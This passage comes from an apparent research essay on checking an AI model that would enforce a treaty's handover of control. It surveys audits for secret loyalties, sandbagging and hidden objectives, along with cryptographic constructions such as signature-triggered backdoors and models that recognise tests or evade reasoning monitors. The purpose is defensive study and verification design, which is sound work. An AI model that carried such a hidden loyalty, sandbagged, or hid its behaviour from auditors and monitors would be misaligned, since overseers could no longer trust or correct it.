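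The founders can do more by accepting only data that several independent archives had stored before anyone proposed the treaty, and by comparing the project's copy with the archives. The project could then hardly have written the data to influence this model. Outsiders might still have tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne mention a security researcher who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and the text let users get around the model's safety rules. But a project could exploit such a flaw only if it knew about it.

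### Who should train the model

In all the systems above, one party trains the model and others check it. The founders could instead train the enforcement model together. They would agree on the program and the data, generate the starting weights from nine sets of dice throws, and have three founders that don't trust each other run the same training in parallel. After every step, the three would compare hashes and stop if one differed. Changing the run secretly would then require all three to cooperate.

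The nine founders should jointly train the model only on material that all of them have had a chance to inspect and reject. Any founder might want a model that secretly favours it, and one dishonest contribution to the pooled training data can spoil the result. The key ceremony doesn't have this weakness, because the founders add their random numbers together and one honest contribution is enough to protect the total.

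The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 48 GPUs in 29.5 days, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is roughly $100,000, including the extra computing needed to make the training exactly repeatable. A model that interprets a treaty would have to be much more capable. If it had 100 times the parameters and ten times the training data, it would take about 1,000 times the computing to train. Three parallel runs would then cost around $300 million, which nine governments could afford for a treaty of this importance.

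Secrecy may be the bigger problem. To train the model jointly, the project would have to share its methods with states that might use them to build a rival. The founders could avoid this by using only published methods, but the model would then be weaker. It would be more likely to get a complicated case wrong, or to be misled by a document that the project's own AI had written.

The recipients could also train the model without the project. This would remove the project's best opportunity to plant an override, and the project would not have to reveal anything. The recipients would still have to avoid the project's coding tools and existing models, and any data written by either. Their model would probably also be less capable, since they are behind in AI. The project could object that a model the recipients trained alone might contain a trigger that made it order the handover early, so it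 would be entitled to the same sealed record, data and chance to rerun every step.

For the running example, joint training with published methods looks like the best choice, as long as the resulting model is good enough for the job. The enforcement model has to judge whether a short list of conditions holds, and the founders can make that easier by writing conditions that need little interpretation. If only the project's most advanced AI could apply the terms, the founders would have to rely on a training history they could not read or afford to rerun in full.

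## Testing the finished enforcement model for hidden loyalties

If the founders can't read or rerun the training history, they can examine only the finished enforcement model. They should test it even if the history looks clean, because whoever read the history may have missed harmful data. In black-box tests, the verifier sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tests also use the model's weights and internal activity.

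### From a fixed phrase to a standing loyalty

In May, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, set out a research agenda that describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first is when the loyalty activates. It might need a particular phrase, or the model might assess every situation for a chance to help its principal, the actor it secretly serves. The second is what the model does then, which could be one fixed action or whatever seems most useful to the principal. In an enforcement model, the four combinations might look like this:

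| | One fixed action | Any useful action |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a set phrase** | Rules that the conditions have not been met | Finds the most convincing reason for delay in whatever file it has |
| **Assesses every situation** | Asks for one more safety review whenever the project would lose power | Doubts a witness, reinterprets a term or asks for more evidence, but only when this helps the project and looks honest |

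The top left is an ordinary backdoor, but the bottom right is much harder to recognise. Suppose a model of the bottom-right kind applies the treaty correctly in every rehearsal. On handover day the conditions are met, but the project's leaders are about to lose their posts, and the model rules that one of the safety reports is two days too old. Nobody could prove a hidden loyalty from that ruling alone, because the treaty does require recent reports and a strict but honest judge might have ruled the same way.

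Some tools for finding backdoors work backwards from the shortcut that a trigger creates between an input and a fixed response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a broad loyalty may have no such shortcut, but it also identifies two advantages for the verifier. First, the list of actors for whom somebody might build a loyalty is limited, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. Second, a model that evaluates every case for the benefit of the actor it serves may leave traces of this in its internal activity, even when it takes no action.

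Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods can produce the broadest kind of loyalty. But a loyalty need not be deliberate. Their main real-world example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it was looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, which xAI said was unintended. Similar behavior in an enforcement model would still count as an override, like any other accidental flaw.

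### Asking the model, or starting its answer

The simplest test is to ask the model whom it serves. Lamerton and Roger tried this and four related techniques on their models that secretly favour a politician. These were three standard models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a less selective variant of the 7-billion-parameter model. The standard models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time in the situations meant to trigger it, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar situations that lacked a crucial element.

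The researchers simulated auditors with five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows which situation activates this loyalty.
4. The auditor knows the principal, but not the situation.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, they collected 30 answers per technique from each model. At the first three levels, none of the 1,800 answers revealed the loyalty. The techniques began to work only at level 4, once the auditor could name the politician:

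| Technique | What the auditor does | Answers that revealed the loyalty at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Asks about the loyalty | 13 of 120 |
| Partial answer | Writes the start of a confession and lets the model finish it | 1 of 120 |
| Partial private notes | Does the same with notes that look hidden from the user | 0 of 120 |
| Plain text | Removes the chat format and lets the model continue a document | 7 of 120 |
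| Both sides | Lets the model write the user's messages as well as its own | 8 of 120 |

The best result for a single technique on a single model was 5 answers out of 30, or 17%. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. On three other versions of the middle model, no technique got more than 1 answer out of 30.

A confession isn't proof either. Models under this kind of pressure often make up hidden objectives they don't have. Across the whole experiment, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger read them and found that only 71 did. If the enforcement model "admits" that it serves the project, the verifier should treat this as a lead and look for rulings that confirm it.

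Denials are even weaker evidence, because models without a planted loyalty also give misleading accounts of their choices. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which models chose activities for users. Many of the models tended to pick the options they had rated as preferable, and they almost never told users this. Sometimes a model's written reasoning showed that it had picked an option deliberately, while its answer suggested that the choice was random. The founders should therefore require the enforcement model's full reasoning along with each ruling, although a model with a hidden loyalty could leave its real reason out of both.

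### Automated scenarios, and honest models that look loyal

A hidden loyalty may show only in certain situations, so the verifier has to create many of them. Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic, uses one AI model to invent scenarios and play the other characters, and another to score the resulting conversations. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level of knowledge. At the first three levels, the loyal behaviour never appeared, and Petri's scores for the loyal models were close to those for ordinary ones.

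At level 5, Petri had information about both the politician and the situation. The three standard models showed the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, from smallest to largest. The smallest model's 40% does not show that the audit detected its loyalty, because the same model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was given a loyalty. Without the loyalty, it often agreed to help with extreme requests on the politician's behalf. An auditor who tested only the loyal model would have correctly suspected a loyalty, but because of behaviour that the model already showed without one.

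Suppose a verifier gives the enforcement model 100 difficult case files in which the project is about to lose control, and the model rules for delay in 30 of them. Those rulings could reflect loyalty to the project, but they could also reflect ordinary caution, since a model that takes safety conditions seriously will sometimes delay. To tell the difference, the verifier needs to know how often the same model would delay if someone else were about to lose control.

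### Comparing the project with matched alternatives

Most auditors looking for a secret loyalty don't know whose interests it serves. Lamerton and Roger point out that auditors could test every plausible principal in every plausible situation, but the number of conversations quickly becomes impractical. With 50 principals, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, the test would take 50,000 conversations. The verifier of a handover already has a main suspect, the project, so it needs only 1,000 conversations, plus another 1,000 for each alternative principal used as a comparison. It also knows that the project would want the model to provide a reason to delay.

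The comparison changes the names and keeps everything else the same. Lamerton and Roger put four other politicians in their principal's place and collected 50 answers for each, using the five techniques above at level 5. The middle model revealed a loyalty in 18% of answers about its real principal and 4–8% of those about the others. The difference is encouraging, but 18% of 50 is only nine answers. They would have needed nearly 300 answers per politician to distinguish 18% from 8% reliably.

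A participant in a July hackathon found the same pattern in another model with a planted loyalty. According to *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, the model denied any loyalty when questioned. But when the participant gave it business scenarios that were identical except for the company name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The write-up covers a single model and gives no counts for these comparisons, so it is only an illustration.

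In the running example, the verifier could write a set of case files, each in two versions. In the first version, the project holds control and the successor body is due to receive it. In the second, their roles are swapped, so a delay would hurt the project. Both versions have the same dates, safety reports, treaty terms and correct ruling. An overcautious model will delay about equally often in both versions, while a model loyal to the project will delay more often in the first.

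To choose the number of files, let p be the delay rate in the second version and q the rate in the first. Suppose that the verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of files it needs is roughly:

n = 13 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 13 comes from these two percentages. If the model delays in 5% of the files when the project would gain from the transfer:

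| Delay rate when the project would lose | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 120 |
| 10% | 715 |
| 6% | About 13,500 |

Suppose the verifier writes 715 files, each in two versions. The model delays 79 times in the first version, where the project would lose control, and 36 times in the second, where it would gain control. In 20 files the model delays in both versions, which reveals nothing about whom it favours. It delays only in the first version of 59 files and only in the second version of 16. If the names made no difference, these 75 files should split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 59 to 16 would happen by chance less than once in a million. The project could still argue about the cause, but it could hardly deny that the model treats it differently.

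The files should be close cases, because a biased model has little room to favour anyone when the answer is obvious. They also need to differ in substance, because a verifier that wrote ten files and reworded each 70 times would mostly learn how the model rules on those ten.

The model's training data will include a great deal about the United States and its AI companies and nothing about a successor body that does not exist yet, so the model might treat the project as more trustworthy even if nobody planted a loyalty. The verifier should therefore add versions in which Japan or Germany runs the project, and others with invented organisations. A loyalty can also extend to actors who resemble the principal. Lamerton and Roger's less selective model acted loyally towards other politicians in up to 19% of conversations about them, mainly when they were similar to its principal. If the verifier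 compared the project only with other American organisations, the model might favour all of them and the test would show no difference.

Equal delay rates would be good evidence against a loyalty that activates whenever the project is about to lose power, as long as the model does not recognise the files as tests. They would not be evidence against a loyalty activated by a password, because none of the files would contain the password.

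### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it calculates lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer of the network to the next. A verifier who has the model's weights can record these activations and look for signs of a loyalty that the model's answers don't show.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. The verifier records activations from two kinds of text, such as honest and deceptive answers, finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates them, and can then calculate that sum for new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they receive a trigger. The probes detected the hidden behaviour even though they were built from examples containing neither the trigger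 nor the harmful behaviour. The trigger changed the activations so much that many different weighted sums would have revealed it.

This result is more useful on handover day than before it. The probe reacts when the model reads a trigger, so it can't help a verifier who never types one. But the founders could attach a probe to the enforcement program and hold back any ruling when the probe reacts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers another kind of alarm by training a second model to produce the same activations as the suspect model on ordinary text. If the two then differ sharply on a new document, the suspect model may be doing something it doesn't do on ordinary text. Here too, the document has to contain the trigger.

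Probes are getting larger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes some that combine activations from several layers and many words, and concludes that probes can catch deception that a model's written reasoning does not mention. A project could still try to train the enforcement model to evade probes. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether the sleeper-agent result would hold for models trained to resist detection.

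Other tools translate a model's activations into terms the verifier can understand. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic, such as government regulation. An activation oracle is a separate model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. If either tool repeatedly detected the project's interests in the enforcement model's activations while the model was reading a neutral file about deadlines, the verifier would have a reason to investigate. It would still need to compare the results with those for other organisations, because any model that reads about the project will represent it in its activations.

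### How auditors do when they don't know the answer

Researchers have tested these tools in blind exercises, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three teams had the weights and the training data, and they searched the data for material about the scoring system, in some cases with help from sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. This is a strong argument for giving the verifier the training data as well as the weights.

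*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. An enforcement model that overlooked good evidence that the treaty's conditions held would be doing something similar. One team prepared five versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. Two underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give any version odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

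A second team of three or four people spent 160 working hours on the five models, using transcripts, questions and probes. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two out of five right, while random guessing would get two and a half on average. Retraining a model on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but some honest models also improved, which made the results hard to interpret.

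Most of the mistakes came from the odd habits, which made honest models look suspicious in transcripts and also set off the probes. A project could use the same trick by giving the enforcement model a dozen harmless habits for the verifier to spend its time on. The founders should refuse a model with unexplained habits, even if each one looks innocent.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the audit many times. They prepared 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

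| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of Petri's scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written partial answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

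The last tool did harm because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other white-box tools helped with some of the easier models. In one model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts with conversation alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. But automatically written partial answers did better, with 15. A project that built in a loyalty on purpose would try to match the models that hid their behaviour best. On those models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

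One of the 14 behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools beforehand on some of the models with this behaviour, so the benchmark is not a clean test of how well the tools find loyalties that were not used in tuning.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a more recent tool, a small add-on that causes a model to report behaviours it has learned. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, about as often as with the best tool in the table. When they applied it to a replica of the model from Marks's exercise, the replica reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two when they questioned it without the add-on. It never stated the objective behind them. With the add-on, the UK institute's two sandbaggers reported sandbagging in 33.0% of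 answers. Similar models that did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of answers, so a single report would be weak evidence.

The add-on's reporting rate also depends on where a behaviour came from. Shenoy and colleagues built the add-on from a general model and many variants of that model. For two behaviours, the reporting rate was 22–26% when only a variant had the behaviour, but 8–10% when the general model already had it. If the project's general model already had a hidden loyalty before anyone turned it into an enforcement model, the founders could expect the add-on to report it less often.

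### White-box tests aimed at loyalties

Few researchers have published white-box tests of secret loyalties. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* lists such tests among possible projects for future participants in its training programme for AI safety researchers. *LoyalLens*, a tool released in July, is an early attempt. Its developers compared small loyal models with controls trained almost identically. A probe perfectly distinguished each loyal model from its control, even on text that did not mention the principal. On models from the same family, Lamerton and Roger's black-box techniques had found nothing without the principal's name.

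The founders could not repeat this with the enforcement model. They would need a copy that was identical except for the loyalty, and they could make one only if they already knew what the loyalty was. Comparing the enforcement model with an ordinary one would not reveal a loyalty, because a probe can distinguish almost any two models that were trained differently. The probe for loyalty to one principal also failed to detect loyalty to another.

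Another part of *LoyalLens* looks more useful for the handover. It measures how much a model favours the principal in general and, separately, how much that favouritism increases when the principal has more at stake. The planted models favoured their principal, but no more strongly as the stakes rose. The verifier could add this test to its case files by varying what the project would lose, from a minor office to control of the whole system. If the model's delay rate rises with the project's losses but not with anyone else's, that would be evidence of something closer to a real loyalty than to a good opinion of the project.

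*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the most promising new method. It studied five models that behaved well unless their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers. In that case, the models showed one of five faults, such as leaving out obvious risks. An enforcement model that hid its loyalty until the real handover day would behave similarly. Ten kinds of questioning, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from honest ones.

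Kane and colleagues then briefly trained each model on open examples of the fault, letting only a small share of its weights change, often about 5%. The models that already had the fault began to show it everywhere sooner than the honest ones. When the researchers let too many weights change, the honest models learned the fault just as well and the difference vanished. Unlike a probe for a trigger, this method does not require the auditor to guess which situation activates the behaviour. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, even when the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. However, the seven did not include the model with the pro-Russian loyalty, and the researchers had chosen models whose behaviour was fairly clear.

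The verifier could combine this method with matched alternatives by briefly training several copies of the enforcement model, one on rulings that favour the project, another on rulings that favour Japan, and so on. If the copy trained to favour the project learned much faster than the rest, this would suggest it had less to learn. Nobody has tried this on a secret loyalty, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The retrained copies would be dangerous if somebody installed one, by mistake or on purpose, but their hashes would not match the approved model's, so the founders' other checks should catch the swap.

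### Telling a rehearsal from handover day

All the tests of the model's behaviour assume that it acts in a test as it would in the real handover. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean rehearsals would be good evidence against a loyalty that affected its behaviour in 1% of them. But a model that recognised every rehearsal could behave perfectly in a million of them and still delay the real handover.

Current models recognise some tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November, recorded more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This suggests that an enforcement model built from a similar system could distinguish a careless test from real use, and that its written reasoning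 might not reveal that it had done so. These findings do not imply that GPT-6.2 Astra has a secret loyalty.

The founders have an advantage here over a chatbot developer because they decide everything the enforcement model reads. It doesn't need internet access, and it can take the date from the case file. Rehearsals can use the same machines, the same file format and real documents from recent months, with only a few decisive facts changed. Files with the two sides reversed are the most likely to look artificial, since the model may know from its training which side currently holds control. The verifier should include some rehearsals whose differences from reality the model can't check.

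The founders can also keep testing on the day of the ruling by submitting the real file with 99 altered versions in random order, some with the project and the successor reversed. No ruling would take effect until the founders had compared all 100. A model secretly loyal to the project would have to identify the real file or reveal its bias by favouring the project in every version. The comparison would miss a set phrase that made the model refuse every transfer if the phrase appeared in all the files, but the founders would notice that the model had suddenly started refusing everything.

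### Whether planted models are a fair test

Researchers made all the loyal models in these experiments for testing, except Grok, and a real one might be easier or harder to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs may be too easy to catch. Narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that developed over long and varied training might be spread more thinly. Lamerton and Roger's models reacted less reliably to Petri than to the researchers' own test conversations, and the researchers expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could do better.

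Taylor and colleagues mention a reason why planted models might instead be too hard to detect. Their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so there was no written reasoning to expose them. A model that developed the same habit by accident might reason about it in writing, which would make it easier to detect. This offers little reassurance in a handover, where the founders are worried about a project that plants a loyalty deliberately, as the institute's first team planted its sandbagging. As with code scanners, the project could also keep changing the enforcement model until it passed every published test.

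The auditors in these experiments were limited too. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the human team in the UK exercise had a total of six person-weeks. A verifier with today's best models and several months might do much better.

The founders could estimate how well the verifier detects hidden loyalties by testing it on models as close as possible to the enforcement model. A team from one group of countries would give 20 copies a hidden loyalty that makes them delay and leave 20 others honest. The verifier would then test all 40 without knowing which were which. If it found 12 of the 20 loyal copies, its detection rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 39% to 78%. Its results on the honest copies would show how often it raises false alarms. A project with better AI than the founders could probably hide a loyalty better than their team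 did, so the verifier should treat 60% as an optimistic estimate of its chance of catching the project.

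## What no test can rule out, and how to depend less on the model

Better tools and more time would raise the verifier's detection rate, but not to 100%. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would go undetected under any practical amount of questioning. The founders therefore also need a mechanism that works even if the enforcement model is disloyal.

### A trigger that only its owner can write

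The proof is in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company leaves a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants a fee to change a few unimportant digits in their applications so that the model approves their loans.

In the running example, the project could do this with a digital signature. It keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the enforcement model, along with a small calculation that treats part of each case file as a possible signature of the rest. If m is the main text and s is the part that might be a signature:

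ruling(m, s) = "delay", if s is a valid signature of m

ruling(m, s) = the honest model's ruling, otherwise

The backdoored model differs from the honest one only on files that carry a valid signature. Finding such a file without the private key would mean forging a signature, so if forgery is impractical, finding the backdoor by querying the model is too. This black-box result applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Nearly all cryptography makes the same assumption.

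The project would still have to get a signature into the real case file. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, or about 154 decimal digits, so a safety report with a table of 200 measurements could carry one across the last digits of the numbers. A verifier that caught the project doing this once still couldn't produce a second example, because each signature is valid for only one text.

Like the twenty-letter password, a simpler trigger would also survive random testing. Suppose that it is one particular 128-bit value and the verifier tries a million random ones. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so the chance of hitting the right one is:

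10^6 / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 3 × 10^−33

A verifier that had tried a billion values a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion.

Access to the weights helps the verifier more when the trigger is a fixed value than when it is a signature. To recognise a fixed value, the model has to compare its input with something, and the verifier may be able to work backwards from that to the trigger. With a signature, the weights contain only the public key, which doesn't reveal how to sign anything. The verifier might still notice the signature check itself, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. But they point out that some signature checks fit in a network only four layers deep, which would be a tiny part of a large model.

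They also show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training leaves it unchanged. Shulman's idea of making a backdoor harmless through more training would then fail, although weights that never changed during training would themselves be suspicious.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

The same paper has a separate white-box result, in which the verifier sees all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. It covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. Each hidden unit uses these weights to calculate the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, and training adjusts only how the network combines the cosines.

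An honest trainer draws the random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), but a dishonest one can draw them from a distribution that looks the same and has a secret direction built into it. Adding that direction to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden unit changes sign and the model's answer flips. The dishonest trainer can otherwise follow the agreed program exactly and use the agreed data. To detect the substitution from the random numbers, the verifier would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions) that cryptographers believe is impractical to solve.

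This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other input.

It may not give its owner much power either. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the secret can find inputs that fool such a model at least as well. Their own construction fixes this and works for deeper networks. Adding a secret set of numbers to any input leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so two very different inputs look nearly alike to the model, and nobody without the secret can practically find such a pair. With suitable dimensions, even unlimited computing power would barely help a verifier distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones. But the network must meet three conditions:

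- Its first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers.
- In the remaining layers, small changes never become very large, and large changes never become very small.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

### What carries over to language models

An ordinary language model doesn't meet these conditions, since training changes its first layer along with the rest. The 2022 white-box proof doesn't cover it either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof compares a network's weights with a known random distribution, and that nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the idea to modern image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees than Bogdanov and colleagues obtain for their special networks.

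For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) relies on more demanding tools. Its method for neural networks uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, and which is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest models in such proofs have to contain scrambled parts. The founders could refuse any model that has them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another construction, which builds cryptography into a language model's weights. Nobody without the secret can practically trigger that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but a verifier might be able to tell that something is there.

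So a verifier that can only query the enforcement model can never certify that it has no backdoor, however many queries it makes. It is less clear whether access to the weights would be enough. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary language model can escape every practical inspection, but no existing inspection method can prove that a model has no backdoor.

A result from October narrows the ways the project could plant a cryptographic trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell it how to respond to each input. If those examples can teach the model a secret rule, the same number of examples can teach it to the verifier's model, so a rule too hard for the verifier's model to learn is also too hard to plant this way. In tests on four language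 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The project therefore couldn't teach the enforcement model to recognise signatures just by slipping labelled examples into the training data. It would have to do something else, such as editing the weights or choosing random numbers dishonestly. The founders would block both if they used dice to set the starting weights and reran every training step. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar precaution, with random numbers supplied by the client or by several servers, at least one of which is honest. The same applies to the general model behind the enforcement model.

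Ordinary triggers remain possible. Kaneko assumes that the verifier already has examples of the trigger, and before handover day it will probably have none.

### Whether this year's mathematics changes the theorems

All these proofs, except the proof that Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is undetectable, assume that certain problems are hard, and AI systems have overturned several beliefs of this kind this autumn. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs in late October that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and that a simpler proof has since appeared. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

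The backdoor theorems rest on a weaker assumption, that no algorithm can forge signatures or solve the lattice problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. The gap between polynomial and exponential time is large. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is far faster than an exponential one, but it still needs 2^100 steps for a problem of size 10,000.

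The refutation has led to slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents one such attack. ChatGPT wrote the note at Smart's prompting. The attack depends on a theorem from the October work and would be faster than existing methods only for astronomically large problems.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) describes a second discovery, Anthropic's quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The white-box theorem relies on lattices without such patterns. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that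 some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them. Even against structured lattices, the new attack would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations at current key sizes.

The third development came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies have not published the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods. The black-box theorem works with essentially any secure signature scheme, so the project could use a newer one for a backdoor. If it had used an older one, anyone who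 learned to forge that scheme's signatures could trigger the backdoor too.

As of early December 2026, the theorems still hold. The news matters more for the founders' keys, because the key ceremony described earlier uses elliptic-curve points and the locks may use older signature schemes. Quantum-resistant protection was a sensible extra when the main worry was a future quantum computer, but the founders should now require it from the start.

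### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defender asks the model random questions and uses its replies to work out the answer to the question the attacker cares about, without asking the model that question.

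Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 3 but has a backdoor that gives a wrong answer for 100. The user picks a random number, say 37, and runs the program on 137 and 37. It returns 411 and 111, and the difference is 300, the correct answer for 100. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs and each input looks random on its own, this method fails at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes failure very unlikely.

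This works because the answers to different multiplication questions are related in a fixed way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks that are close to linear or polynomial formulas, and for some yes-or-no tasks, such as those that depend on only a few inputs. Treaty rulings have no such structure, so you can't work out how a model should rule on one case file from how it ruled on two random others.

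Adding noise can be used more widely but gives weaker protection. The 2022 paper analyses a method that makes many slightly altered copies of an input and averages the model's answers, which removes any trigger smaller than the alterations. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, or encode the trigger so that it survives some damage. A dishonest trainer could also make the model give the wrong answer for every input close to the targeted one.

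Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a different question that suits handover day better. The defender doesn't have to decide whether the model has a backdoor, only whether the file in front of it sets one off. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the range of files it will see.
2. Chance picks one of those files as the trigger.
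3. The attacker makes a second model that gives the wrong answer on that file but agrees with the honest model on almost all others.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random file, or the second model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can nearly always tell whether a given file sets off the backdoor, provided the backdoor affects few enough files. The more flexible the type of model, the smaller that number has to be. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers to random files, then runs them on the given file. The random files will rarely include one that sets off the backdoor, so most of the new models don't learn it. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about the given file, the defender flags it.

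When the defender has limited computing power, this defence works for any type of model that is easy to learn from examples. A faster defence exists for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are evenly distributed, the defender only needs to check whether the file led to an unusually long series of questions. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all reasonably small circuits. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the founders have no guarantee that an efficient defence would work for an enforcement model.

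The verifier can still use the method as an alarm by training several small models on the enforcement model's rulings in thousands of ordinary case files, then comparing their answers on the real case. A sudden disagreement would be a good reason to investigate if the case is easy, but in a close case the small models might disagree for innocent reasons.

The game also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose it, defence could fail even for very simple types of model. Inspectors from the recipients should therefore assemble the case file, and the project should have no control over its wording.

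### Giving the model less to decide

Most of a handover doesn't need an AI model. The release program can check the date, count the safety reports, confirm who signed them and reject any that are too old. The program is short enough for the founders to prove correct. The weights stay locked until six founders use their shares. The enforcement model could then answer just one question, such as whether any report describes a serious fault that nobody has fixed.

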